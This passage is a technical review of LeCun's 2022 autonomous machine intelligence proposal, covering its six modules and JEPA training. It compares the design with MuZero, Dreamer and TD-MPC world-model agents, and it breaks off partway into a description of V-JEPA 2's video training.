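# How much of LeCun's autonomous machine intelligence architecture has been built

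## The 2022 proposal and what would count as building it

Autonomous machine intelligence is Yann LeCun's name for an AI agent that would learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and would choose its actions by predicting their consequences. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposed a design for such an agent in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper posted on the review site OpenReview in June 2022. The paper contains nearly fifty pages of diagrams, equations and argument, but no experiments. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs and a professor at New York University, according to the contributor note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026).

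A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. The driving systems of 2022 were less reliable, even after millions of simulated trials and training on enormous amounts of data from human experts. LeCun suspects the difference is that the teenager already has a world model, an internal understanding of how things move and what follows from what. A driver with such a model can predict that a fast car will skid on a bend without having to skid many times first. He wanted machines to acquire a world model largely by observation, because trial and error in the real world is expensive and dangerous. He also wanted them to reason in a way that fits gradient-based learning, the usual method of training neural networks, which adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces an error. Finally, he wanted them to plan at several levels at once, from catching a train down to moving a foot.

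LeCun's aim has hardly changed since. In September 2026 the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) published *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), an edited transcript of his keynote at ECCV, a computer-vision conference. In it he again complains that machines learn far too slowly, using the same example of a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours.

LeCun writes that others had already formulated "almost all" of the ideas in the design. Engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1950s, and researchers were training neural networks as models for control by the early 1990s. LeCun claims as his contribution the assembly of these parts into a complete agent in which every module is differentiable, meaning that one can compute how a small change in a module's input would change its output. He also claims a hierarchical form of a predictive network called JEPA, along with a family of methods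 for training it and a way to plan with it when the future is uncertain. A learned world model in a running system may therefore well be older than the 2022 paper, and finding one shows that this part exists but does not test the full assembly.

### Six modules and one number

In LeCun's design, a robot arm that has to push a mug to a mark on a table would use a perception module to estimate the current state of the world from a camera image. The module does this with an encoder, a neural network that turns an observation into a much shorter list of numbers, called a representation or latent state. A useful encoder for this task would keep the mug's position and drop the table's wood grain.

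The world model predicts the state that will follow a given arm movement. It also fills in what the sensors missed, such as the patch of table behind the mug. Since the world is not fully predictable, the model should be able to produce several plausible futures. LeCun regards designing and training this module as the main obstacle to AI progress over the coming decades.

The cost module reduces a state to a single number, the energy, which LeCun describes as the agent's level of discomfort. Its intrinsic cost is hard-wired and serves as the agent's pain, hunger or curiosity. Its critic is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost, so the agent does not have to simulate every plan to the end.

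The actor proposes sequences of actions, searches for one with low energy, and sends commands to the motors. Short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states and their costs, and the critic trains on those records. The configurator takes input from all the other modules and sets them up for the task. It can adjust their parameters, direct their attention, choose subgoals, and change the weight of each term in the cost.

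The links between these parts are all differentiable, so one can trace how a single motor command affects the predicted states and, through them, the final energy. The resulting gradient gives, for each command, how much the energy would rise or fall if the command were slightly stronger. The architecture uses the same calculation to adjust the actions during planning and the networks during learning.

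The agent has only one world model, which the configurator adapts to each task. LeCun argues that this lets the same circuits do many jobs and lets knowledge from one task carry over to another. It also means the agent can deliberate about only one thing at a time, which he thinks is true of people as well. When the agent plans, it compares action sequences only by a single number, the energy, so everything its designers care about must be included in the cost.

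### Predicting representations, and how that can fail

LeCun uses the word "energy" in two senses. In planning, it measures how bad a state is, and in training the world model, it measures how badly two observations fit together. Lower energy is better in both cases, but planning lowers it by changing actions, while training lowers it by changing the networks.

Let $x$ be a short video clip and $y$ the clip that follows it. A model that predicts $y$ itself has to guess every pixel, including the leaves of a tree in the wind and the ripples on a pond. LeCun considers that essentially impossible. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the representation of $y$ instead. One encoder turns $x$ into $s_x$, another turns $y$ into $s_y$, and a predictor tries to get from the first representation to the second. The energy is the prediction error:

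$$E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, z))$$

Here $D$ is a measure of distance, and $z$ is a latent variable, an unobserved input that represents whatever about the future the past does not determine. To judge how well $y$ follows from $x$, the system looks for the $z$ that minimizes $E$. LeCun's example is a car approaching a fork in the road. The representations include the car's position, heading and speed, but omit roadside trees and pavement texture. Because $x$ does not determine which branch the driver will take, $z$ has two values, left and right.

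This error can fall to zero if both encoders output the same constant vector for every input. The representation then carries no information about the input, a failure called collapse. A plain pixel predictor can't collapse this way because its target is the actual clip, which training can't change. A JEPA helps produce its own target, so it needs an additional training mechanism to keep that target informative.

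One way to apply the pressure is contrastive training, in which the model also sees pairs that do not belong together and learns to give them high energy. LeCun argues against it: in the worst case, the number of mismatched pairs that training needs grows exponentially with the size of the representation. He prefers regularized training, which builds the pressure into the quantity that training minimizes. He sets four conditions:

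- $s_x$ should contain as much information as possible about $x$.
- $s_y$ should contain as much information as possible about $y$.
- $s_y$ should be easy to predict from $s_x$.
- $z$ should contain as little information as possible.

His main example is a method called VICReg. It keeps the spread of each component of the representation above a threshold across a batch of training samples, which rules out a constant output. It also pushes the correlation between different components towards zero, which prevents them from all encoding the same information.

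The condition on $z$ prevents another failure. If $z$ is as large as $s_y$, the predictor can ignore the past and copy $z$ to its output. Every future then has some $z$ that gives zero error, so the error no longer distinguishes plausible futures from absurd ones.

The design relies on a conflict between the first three conditions. An encoder that kept everything about $y$ would also keep the ripples, which the predictor can't predict, while one that kept only the easy part would lose information. Training settles on a compromise, which LeCun hopes amounts to abstraction. If it does, JEPAs can be stacked into a hierarchical JEPA, or H-JEPA, in which a higher level takes the representations of the lower level as its input, drops more detail, and predicts further ahead. Drivers, for example, can foresee the exact path of the car for a few seconds but not for the whole trip, though they can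 say roughly when they will arrive.

### Acting with a plan and acting without one

LeCun calls planning with the world model Mode-2 and says it is essentially model-predictive control, a standard method in engineering. The controller uses a model to plan a short stretch ahead, carries out only the beginning of the plan, observes the result, and plans again. Because each new observation corrects the starting point, the model doesn't need to be very accurate far ahead. LeCun divides an episode into seven steps, listed below for the arm and the mug.

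1. Perception. The encoder turns the camera image into a state $s[0]$. The cost module computes the cost of that state and stores it.
2. Action proposal. The actor puts forward a first sequence of movements $a[0], a[1], \ldots$, which may be a poor one.
3. Simulation. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one after another: $s[t+1] = \mathrm{Pred}(s[t], a[t])$, up to a horizon $T$.
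4. Evaluation. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores, $F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t])$. A sequence that leaves the mug far from its mark gets a high total.
5. Planning. The actor changes the sequence so as to lower $F$, for instance by following the gradient from the cost back to the movements. Steps 2 to 5 may have to repeat many times.
6. Acting. The first movement of the best sequence, or the first few, goes to the motors. The next episode then begins with a new image.
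7. Memory. The states and their costs go into short-term memory, where they can later help to train the critic.

Unlike a classical controller, the agent learns its model and part of its cost. LeCun leaves the search method in step 5 open. Gradient-based search is efficient when the cost changes smoothly with the actions. When the cost jumps or the choices are discrete, he allows gradient-free methods such as dynamic programming and tree search. The seven steps describe the case where each plan leads to one predicted future. In an uncertain world, the agent would have to repeat the simulation with different values of the latent variable.

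Mode-1 skips the search. A policy network inside the actor maps the state directly to an action, $a[0] = A(s[0])$. The agent still records the state's cost. It can also have the world model predict one step ahead, wait for the next image, and use the prediction error to correct the model. But it has no gradient for its actions, because the chain from a push to its cost runs through a real table and a real mug, which can't be differentiated. The world model is meant to provide a differentiable substitute for them. Without that substitute, the agent would have to try many slightly different pushes and measure the results, as classical policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning do, and LeCun calls that slow and potentially dangerous.

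The agent can also use its plans to train the policy. It first runs Mode-2 to find a good sequence $a^*[0], a^*[1], \ldots$. Training then adjusts the policy to reduce $D(a^*[t], A(s[t]))$, the gap between the planned action and the policy's action in the same state. After enough examples, the policy gives roughly the right action in a single pass. The agent can then act on the policy alone, or use its output as the first proposal in step 2 to shorten the search. An agent may have many such policies and run several at once, but it has only one world model to plan with. LeCun likens this to how people acquire skills, deliberating slowly at first and later acting with little thought.

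He named the modes by analogy with Daniel Kahneman's System 1 and System 2, the fast and slow kinds of human thinking. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) cites earlier work that finds the mapping incorrect. This criticism matters little to an engineer, since the two procedures are well defined without the psychology.

### What LeCun left unsolved

Meta published a preview of the design in February 2022, four months before the full paper. That preview, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), lists several matters as still undefined: how to train the critic, how to build and train the configurator, and how to use the memory. The June paper describes a simple way to train the critic, which retrieves a past state from memory and learns to predict the intrinsic cost that the agent recorded some time later. The paper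 still lists the configurator and the memory as open problems, and it adds others.

LeCun's first question was whether anyone can build a hierarchical JEPA and train it from video. He suggested that it might learn about edges and depth first, then objects, then the fact that hidden objects still exist, and finally gravity and momentum. This is a hypothesis, and he offers no evidence that training would produce this sequence. LeCun and others have worked on hierarchy since. He co-authored *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a two-level world model to plan in three suites of navigation and manipulation tasks. This is a narrower achievement than learning concepts of physics from ordinary video.

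The latent variable $z$ was another gap. It has to carry little information, which could mean making it discrete, low-dimensional, sparse or noisy, but LeCun did not know which would work best. He also did not describe how an agent should go through the possible values of $z$, though he says a planner may need an extra mechanism for it. People do something similar when they look at a Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations.

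LeCun was more cautious about the search for actions than his diagrams suggest. Differentiable modules make gradient search possible in principle, but he wrote that the optimization "may be very difficult in practice". This concession matters more than it may seem, because the first contribution he claims is an architecture in which every module is differentiable. If planners mostly have to search without gradients, that design loses much of its purpose, though it would still help with learning.

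LeCun called the short-term memory "somewhat fuzzy", both in its structure and in how it would represent beliefs about the world. He considered the key-value memories of earlier neural networks a candidate, but doubted that they would easily support complex planning.

LeCun called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal. It has to break a complex task into subgoals and prepare the agent for each in turn. He explicitly left the question of how it could learn to do this to future research. The question was still open in March 2026, when Dupoux, LeCun and Malik proposed a controller with a related job in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* and wrote that they could offer only a blueprint.

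These gaps are of different kinds. Researchers can find out whether an H-JEPA can learn from video by training one. The configurator offers nothing to test yet, because the proposal describes what it should do but not how it would work. LeCun also warned that some flaws might prove unsolvable within the architecture as he had specified it.

### Two standards and a chess engine

A module can count as built by either of two standards. Under the functional standard, it is built if some component does its job, however that component was made. Under the specification standard, it is built only if it is made and connected as the 2022 paper says. The specification standard requires the world model to be a network that learned mainly from observation, predicts representations, can express more than one future, and passes gradients from the cost back to the actions.

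The 2022 proposal specifies some modules more strictly than others. LeCun requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside changes can alter it. For the actor, he accepts almost any search method. He describes what the configurator connects to and what it should achieve, and suggests that it might work by feeding extra input tokens to the other networks. Because the criteria for building a module can't be stricter than the proposal itself, the configurator could count as built on rather weak evidence.

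A classical chess engine, the kind programmers wrote by hand before neural networks entered computer chess, shows how much the two standards can differ. One example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In such an engine, the rules of chess serve as the world model, since they give the exact position that follows from any move. An evaluation function scores positions by adding weighted terms for material, king safety and so on. Tree search looks for the move with the best prospects. A table stores the positions already searched and their scores, so that the program doesn't have to work them out again.

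The engine follows the Mode-2 routine closely. It takes the current position, proposes moves, simulates them, evaluates the results, improves its choice, plays one move and stores what it computed. After the opponent replies, it starts again. The comparison also holds for how the engine handles the opponent. LeCun treats whatever the agent cannot know as a latent variable, and says that in games the actor must look for the values that maximize the cost. Chess programmers have always done this by assuming that the opponent will find the most damaging reply.

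| Module | What does the job in a classical chess engine | What the 2022 design asks for in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Nothing; the program receives the board as symbols | An encoder that extracts the state from sensor data |
| World model | The rules of chess | Learning from observation; prediction of representations; several possible futures |
| Cost | Checkmate and the evaluation function | A critic that learns from remembered states and costs |
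| Actor | Tree search | A policy that learns from the plans the search finds |
| Short-term memory | A table of examined positions and their scores | A differentiable store on which the critic trains |
| Configurator | At most, code that shifts the evaluation weights as pieces leave the board | A module that sets up all the others for a new task and chooses subgoals |

By the functional standard, the chess engine has four of the six modules, and with those four it plays better than any human. On a generous reading, the configurator might count as a fifth, because many engines change their evaluation weights between the middlegame and the endgame, and changing the weights of the cost is one of the configurator's functions.

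By the specification standard little of this survives. The engine learned none of its parts from observation. Its programmers supplied the rules, the evaluation and the search. No gradient runs from the score back to the moves, and there is no representation, because there was never an image to encode. Two things do hold up. Checkmate is a perfectly good intrinsic cost, hard-wired and beyond the reach of learning, and tree search is among the methods that LeCun permits. (Many newer engines use a trained network for the evaluation, which brings them nearer to his critic and leaves the rest as it was.)

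The engine gets so far with so little learning because chess requires little of it. Dupoux and colleagues point out that when a world's dynamics are known in advance and fairly simple, one can derive the best actions mathematically, without learning. They count chess among the easy cases even for a system that does learn by acting, because it has few possible actions and its states are easy to track. A robot may have 200 to 300 degrees of freedom, and the number of possible actions grows exponentially with them. LeCun made a related point in the 2026 keynote transcribed by 雷峰网, citing Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers can play chess and solve integrals but fail at simple things any animal can do.

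Any claim that a module has been built should therefore include the hardest task on which it has worked. Deep Blue had a world model, for example, but that fact is of no use to a roboticist. The specification standard does not solve this problem by itself. Someone could train a small JEPA to steer a dot through a two-room maze, give it a fixed cost function and a gradient planner, and satisfy nearly every clause that LeCun wrote about the world model. This would show that such a system can be built, but it would be poor evidence that the same design can work in a kitchen, let alone on a motorway.

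The functional standard is still useful, even though a program from the 1990s can meet most of it, because the specification standard can be too strict. Suppose an agent planned and carried out a week of difficult work but made its predictions in words. By the specification standard it would have no world model, which would be correct about the 2022 design but badly misleading about what machines can do. LeCun's proposal contains both a design and a bet that machines need something like it to learn and plan as animals do. The specification standard measures progress on the design, but success by other means would still be evidence about whether the bet is right.

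Judging the six modules separately would not show whether the whole agent has been built. LeCun's main claim to originality is the assembly of the modules, so building each one in a different laboratory would not be enough. By the specification standard, the whole design would count as built only if one system contained all six modules, gradients ran between them, and its configurator could give the same world model a new task.

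## Dreamer, MuZero and TD-MPC: earlier agents with a world model, a critic and an actor

At least three of LeCun's six modules were running together in one program by November 2019, two and a half years before he published the proposal. The program came from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. A model-free agent learns only which actions earn reward, while a model-based agent also learns to predict what its actions will do. In reinforcement learning, "world model" often means only a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, plus another that predicts the reward, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *World Models*.

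Most such agents also have a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state, and a policy, which proposes actions. LeCun's critic is a value function with the sign reversed, since it predicts future cost, and his Mode-1 actor is a policy. LeCun notes that his method for training the critic resembles the one in A2C, an established reinforcement-learning algorithm.

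MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC all combine a world model, a value function and a policy. They differ in what the world model is trained to predict, and in whether the agent plans with it while acting or uses it only during training.

### MuZero: a model of only what matters for the search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier game-playing program, searched through future positions with a perfect simulator of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with three functions that the program learns for itself:

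- The representation function turns past observations, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a hidden state: $s^0 = h(o_1, \ldots, o_t)$.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state: $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value: $p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$.

MuZero chooses a move using Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined action sequences and mostly explores the branches that the policy and the value favour. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then picks an action with a probability proportional to how often the search tried it. It searches again after each real move. This is LeCun's Mode-2, with one of the search methods he allows for discrete choices.

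In training, the program takes a stretch of a stored game, runs the model five steps along the actions that the player really took, and compares its predictions with what happened. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \left[\, L_{\mathrm{reward}}(r^k, u_k) + L_{\mathrm{value}}(v^k, z_k) + L_{\mathrm{policy}}(p^k, \pi_k) \,\right]$$

Each term compares the model's prediction for step $k$ with a target. Here $u$ is the reward from the game, $z$ is the final result or, in Atari, an estimate built from the rewards of the next several steps, and $\pi$ is the set of move probabilities produced by the search. The policy therefore learns to produce in one pass what the search found slowly, which is how LeCun proposes to turn Mode-2 into Mode-1. This worked in Atari, where the trained policy played well with a single simulation, which amounts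 to no search, and extra simulations brought small gains that levelled off at around 100. In Go, search helped much more, and the learned model supported it as well as AlphaZero's perfect model did, even when MuZero had ten seconds to search, compared with roughly a tenth of a second in training.

This loss doesn't compare hidden states with later screens, so the hidden state doesn't have to contain the board, only what helps predict reward, value and policy. MuZero also needs no special protection against total collapse, because a constant hidden state couldn't be used to predict who will win. The drawback is that the model learns only from the reward and the search.

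MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with no knowledge of the rules. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's and its mean was 4,999%. It trained on 20 billion frames, more than ten years of play at the console's normal speed. A second version, which reanalysed old games with the latest network, reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames per game. MuZero's dynamics function returns only one next state, and Schrittwieser and colleagues left random outcomes to future work.

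### Dreamer: practising inside the model

Danijar Hafner and his co-authors built Dreamer around a different use of the world model. The agent practises inside the model and then acts without consulting it for a plan. The third version, DreamerV3, comes from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Its world model, a recurrent state-space model, splits the state into a deterministic part $h_t$ and a random part $z_t$:

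$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

The deterministic part carries forward what has happened so far. While the agent is observing the real environment, an encoder draws $z_t$ from a distribution that depends on $h_t$ and the current image $x_t$. In imagination there is no image, so a predictor draws $\hat{z}_t$ from $h_t$ alone. If the agent imagines opening the same door twice, it may therefore find a different room each time. Dreamer's random part thus allows several futures, a role LeCun later gave to his latent variable. The first version of Dreamer drew the random part from a Gaussian distribution, while later versions use a set of discrete variables, according to *MuDreamer* (2024).

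Three losses train the model. The prediction loss trains it to reconstruct the image from $h_t$ and $z_t$, and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The dynamics loss moves the predictor's distribution towards the encoder's. The representation loss, at a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder's distribution towards the predictor's, so that the encoder tends to keep what is easy to predict. LeCun's training conditions contain the same conflict between keeping information and staying predictable. The danger is that the state becomes trivial to predict and contains too little information about the input. To prevent this, Hafner and colleagues switch off the dynamics and representation losses whenever they fall below a small threshold. But image reconstruction, which LeCun rejects, is the main thing that keeps information in Dreamer's state.

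Each imagined training sequence starts from a state stored from past experience. The world model predicts 16 steps, with the actor choosing every action. The reward predictor scores the steps, and the critic estimates the rewards that would follow the last one. The actor is then updated to favour actions that led to better results than the critic's estimate. In the real environment, the agent samples its actions from the actor without looking ahead. In LeCun's terms, it runs in Mode-1, without planning, using a policy learned from imagined experience.

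DreamerV3 trains its actor by trial and error in imagination, using an estimator called Reinforce that needs only the imagined results and no derivative of the world model. The original Dreamer of 2019 sent gradients back through the model to the actions, as LeCun's 2022 design would, and DreamerV3's model would also allow this.

With one fixed configuration, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, with each agent trained on a single GPU. On the 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames, it beat MuZero with a fraction of the computation. In the experiment most informative for LeCun's argument, Hafner and colleagues removed one learning signal at a time. Performance fell much less when they stopped the reward and value signals from shaping the representation than when they stopped the reconstruction signal. Dreamer thus learns most of what it needs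 about its world by predicting observations, as LeCun argued it should, but it does so with a decoder, which he considers the wrong tool.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft became Dreamer's best-known test. To get a diamond, a player must collect or make twelve items in order, in a newly generated world each time, and experienced people need about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 was the first program to do it from scratch, with no human demonstrations or series of progressively harder lessons. Every agent the team trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time. The team did make blocks easier to break, which otherwise requires holding a key down for a long time. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues published the work in *Nature* in April 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

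*TransDreamerV3* (2025) argues that DreamerV3 solves the diamond task only occasionally, possibly because its recurrent state forgets too much over a long episode. This is compatible with every trained agent having found a diamond at some point, since an agent can do that without finding one in every game.

DreamerV3 learned by playing, which is hardly an option for a robot that can break things. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore gave their next agent, Dreamer 4, only a recording: 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, with their mouse and keyboard actions. The agent could not touch the game until the final test. Training had three phases:

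1. A tokenizer learns to compress the video into representations by reconstructing partly hidden frames. A second network, the dynamics model, then learns to predict those representations from past ones and the actions. Together they have 2 billion parameters.
2. The team adds outputs for actions and rewards, which learn from the recording what players did and which events counted as success.
3. The policy practises inside the model, whose weights now stay fixed, and a value function learns alongside it.

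Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long test games and made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds, in 29%. A vision-language-action model, which the team built on Google's pretrained Gemma 3 and trained to imitate the same players, made the pickaxe in 11%. Practice in imagination helped most with the hardest items. However, the agent followed a fixed list of prompts from one intermediate task to the next and did not work out the steps to a diamond itself.

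A smaller experiment in the same paper matters more for LeCun's programme. Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all the video but hid most of the actions. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model gained 85% of the benefit of having every action on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. They then gave the model actions only from the game's ordinary landscape. It saw the game's two other dimensions, with their lava and black towers, only in video without actions, yet it achieved 76% and 80% of the full benefit there on the same two measures. This is good evidence that a model can learn most of what it knows about its world from video alone, and then needs few recorded actions to learn what actions do, as LeCun hoped in 2022. However, it comes from one video game and from a model whose representations depend on reconstruction.

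People playing inside the model completed 14 of 16 small tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 for the best earlier Minecraft model. But it keeps only 9.6 seconds of context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

### TD-MPC: a short search and an estimate of the rest

TD-MPC, which appeared in March 2022, three months before LeCun's paper, is the closest of the three to his planning procedure. It combines model-predictive control with temporal-difference learning, which trains a value function by comparing each estimate with the reward that follows plus the next estimate. In *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, Hansen, Wang and Su (2022) argued that predicting images is wasteful because the model then has to learn details such as shading. Their agent encodes an observation into a latent state $z_0$, predicts later latent states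 with $z_{t+1} = d(z_t, a_t)$, and never decodes them.

The agent scores a proposed action sequence by

$$\phi = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(z_t, a_t) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H)$$

$R$ is the predicted reward for one step, $Q$ is the value function, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The sum covers the next $H$ steps, where $H$ is only 5, and the final term estimates the rewards after that. For a simulated humanoid running, a few steps are enough to plan the joint movements, and the value function guides the longer-term motion.

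This is nearly LeCun's total cost with the sign reversed, except that he adds the critic's estimate at every predicted state. TD-MPC adds it only at the last one, so it doesn't count the same future rewards twice.

For each decision, the planner samples 512 action sequences, adds a few from the policy, and keeps the 64 with the highest $\phi$. It then samples again near those, and for most tasks it does six rounds in total. This search uses no gradients. The agent executes the first action and then plans again. The policy by itself is faster but generally does worse than the planner.

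The first TD-MPC handled 92 simulated control tasks. Hansen and colleagues report the first documented solution of the "dog" tasks, in which a simulated dog with 38 controls has to stand, walk or run. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) extended the method to 104 tasks with one set of training settings, and it outperformed both DreamerV3 and the original. They also trained a single agent with 317 million parameters on 80 tasks, using 545 million recorded steps from 240 separate agents. It scored 70.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 16.0 for a version with 1 million parameters. Training the larger agent took 33 days on one consumer graphics card.

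The loss that trains TD-MPC2's world model has three terms. Two of them predict reward and value. Hansen and colleagues label the remaining one "joint-embedding prediction":

$$\| d(z_t, a_t) - \mathrm{sg}(h(x_{t+1})) \|^2$$

It measures how far the predicted latent state is from the encoding of what the agent observed next. The symbol sg means that training treats the encoding as a fixed target. Removing the reward and value terms and adding LeCun's regularisers against collapse would produce an action-conditioned JEPA. A JEPA that learns only from video needs those regularisers because it lacks the reward signal that TD-MPC2 can use to keep its representation informative.

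Work on this line continued in 2026. Hansen and others built Newt, which *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a single language-conditioned world model for hundreds of tasks and many kinds of body. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) revises the planning objective so that the agent needs less experience. Task collections have also grown. The dataset in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) covers 210 control tasks, with 427 hours of video and a reward label at every step.

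The older difficulties remain. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2 scored 998 on balancing a pole on a cart but 443 (interval 200 to 680) on making the dog stand, a task on which a variant of the method scored 813. TD-MPC2's planner also depends on continuous actions, as *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) points out, so it cannot be applied directly to games with a fixed set of moves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control and lists robustness, reliable deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems.

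### The three agents against the six modules

| Module | MuZero | DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Encoder for boards and screens | Encoder for images; DreamerV3 also takes other sensor data | Encoder, mostly for joint positions and similar readings |
| World model | One predicted future; learns from reward, value and policy | Several possible futures; learns mainly from reconstruction | One predicted future; learns from latent prediction, reward and value |
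| Cost | Value function as critic; reward comes from the game | Value function as critic; reward comes from the environment, or from labels in Dreamer 4's recording | Value function as critic; reward comes from the environment |
| Actor | Tree search and a policy | A policy only | Sampling search and a policy |
| Short-term memory | Replay buffer (a store of past experience) | Replay buffer; in Dreamer 4, a fixed recording and 9.6 seconds of context | Replay buffer |
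| Configurator | None | None in DreamerV3; in Dreamer 4, a task input that people supply | A learned task code in the multitask version |

By the functional standard, Dreamer, MuZero and TD-MPC all have perception, a world model, a critic and an actor. The critic is only half of LeCun's cost module, and none of them has the other half, a hard-wired intrinsic cost. A replay buffer serves as part of the memory module, because the critic trains on it. The hardest tasks supporting these judgments are playing Go at a professional level, collecting a diamond in Minecraft and making a simulated dog with 38 controls run, all in games or simulators.

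The results are more mixed under the specification standard. MuZero meets none of its four requirements for a world model: it learns more from reward and search than from observation, it doesn't train its hidden states to correspond to later screens, it predicts only one future, and it searches without gradients. TD-MPC2 predicts representations in nearly the way LeCun describes, but it also predicts only one future and searches without gradients. Dreamer learns mainly from observation and can predict several futures, but it relies on a decoder, and DreamerV3 trains its actor without gradients through the model. Each requirement was met by at least one of these agents, but none met all four.

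A deeper difference between these agents and the 2022 design is the source of the reward. LeCun observes that in most reinforcement learning the environment supplies the intrinsic cost, and the agent can learn that function only by acting and observing the reward. In his design, the cost is a function inside the agent, which can evaluate and differentiate it for any state it imagines. He writes that this makes the proposal closer to optimal control than to reinforcement learning. The contrast is less sharp than he makes it, because Dreamer and TD-MPC learn a reward predictor that works much like a built-in cost during planning or practice, although it is reliable only where the agent has already seen rewards.

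This ties the models to their tasks. When Hansen and colleagues moved the first TD-MPC from walking to running, the encoder transferred well, but the dynamics model was more specific to the old task. They had expected something like this, since the model learns only what predicts reward. TD-MPC2 transferred better. After training on 70 tasks, it scored about twice as high on ten new ones as an agent trained from scratch, given the same 20,000 steps of practice, though it still needed that practice and a reward for each new task. Dreamer should depend less on its tasks, since reconstruction teaches it about everything in view, but DreamerV3 also trained a separate agent for each one.

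### Did LeCun rename model-based reinforcement learning?

A critic could argue that LeCun presented an existing design as a new architecture. By June 2022 there were agents that encoded an observation, predicted latent states, added up predicted rewards and a learned value, searched for a good action sequence, executed the first step and trained a policy to shorten the search. LeCun described the same loop but called reward a negative cost. Zidan and colleagues cite an even earlier formulation by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller has an additional module, already named the world model, that learns to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Schmidhuber has publicly accused LeCun of restating such work without due credit.

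In his related-work section, LeCun repeats that most of the ideas are not new and names reinforcement learning as a field that had discussed them at length. He also keeps that field's terms "actor" and "critic". He traces Mode-2 planning to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1991. For learned models, he cites Ha and Schmidhuber's work of 2018, DreamerV2, and PlaNet, the earlier agent from which Dreamer took its recurrent state-space model. He also cites Director, a hierarchical agent from Hafner's group.

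However, LeCun's reference list contains neither MuZero nor TD-MPC, the two agents closest to his planning loop. TD-MPC was only three months old when his paper appeared, so he may have missed it, but MuZero had been public for two and a half years and was among the best-known results in the field. Readers would not learn from his paper that MuZero had already planned at a superhuman level with a learned latent model, or that it had trained its policy on the results of its own search.

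The charge is largely fair for the planning loop but much weaker for the rest of the proposal. MuZero and TD-MPC have nothing like the configurator, and none of the three families has an immutable intrinsic cost. None trains its representation with neither reward nor a decoder, as a JEPA must. In a passage on whether reward is enough, LeCun himself distinguished model-based agents that train their world model on actions and rewards from those that train it to predict the state of the world. In the second group, he wrote, reward plays "a relatively minor role". Dreamer blurs this distinction because its own ablation places it mostly in the second group, alongside LeCun's proposal.

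A practical test separates the two approaches better than their vocabulary does. The test is whether an agent can use a trained world model to plan toward a goal for which it has never received a reward. None of the results above for MuZero, Dreamer or TD-MPC shows an agent doing this. In the closing discussion of the TD-MPC2 paper, Hansen and colleagues suggest that an agent could use the distance between the current observation and the goal as its reward, measured in a representation learned beforehand. In 2023 they considered the use of such rewards for large-scale pretraining an open problem.

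## Perception and the world model in joint-embedding systems

The results for MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC left open whether a system could plan with a world model trained without rewards. Planners built on JEPAs can do this, using a picture of the goal supplied by an operator. Most of these planners have run only in small simulated worlds, but two of them, V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA, have also moved real robot arms. The field is still small. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) counted 5 JEPA-type models among 163 papers that had introduced a world model by June 2026, though their survey is weighted towards models that generate images or video.

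### How V-JEPA 2 learns from video

V-JEPA 2 is the perception half of the first robot system. Researchers at Meta, LeCun among them, trained it on more than a million hours of video, most of it from YouTube, and a million still images. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the training, which goes as follows for each clip:

1. The program cuts the clip into blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels wide, and removes some of them at random.
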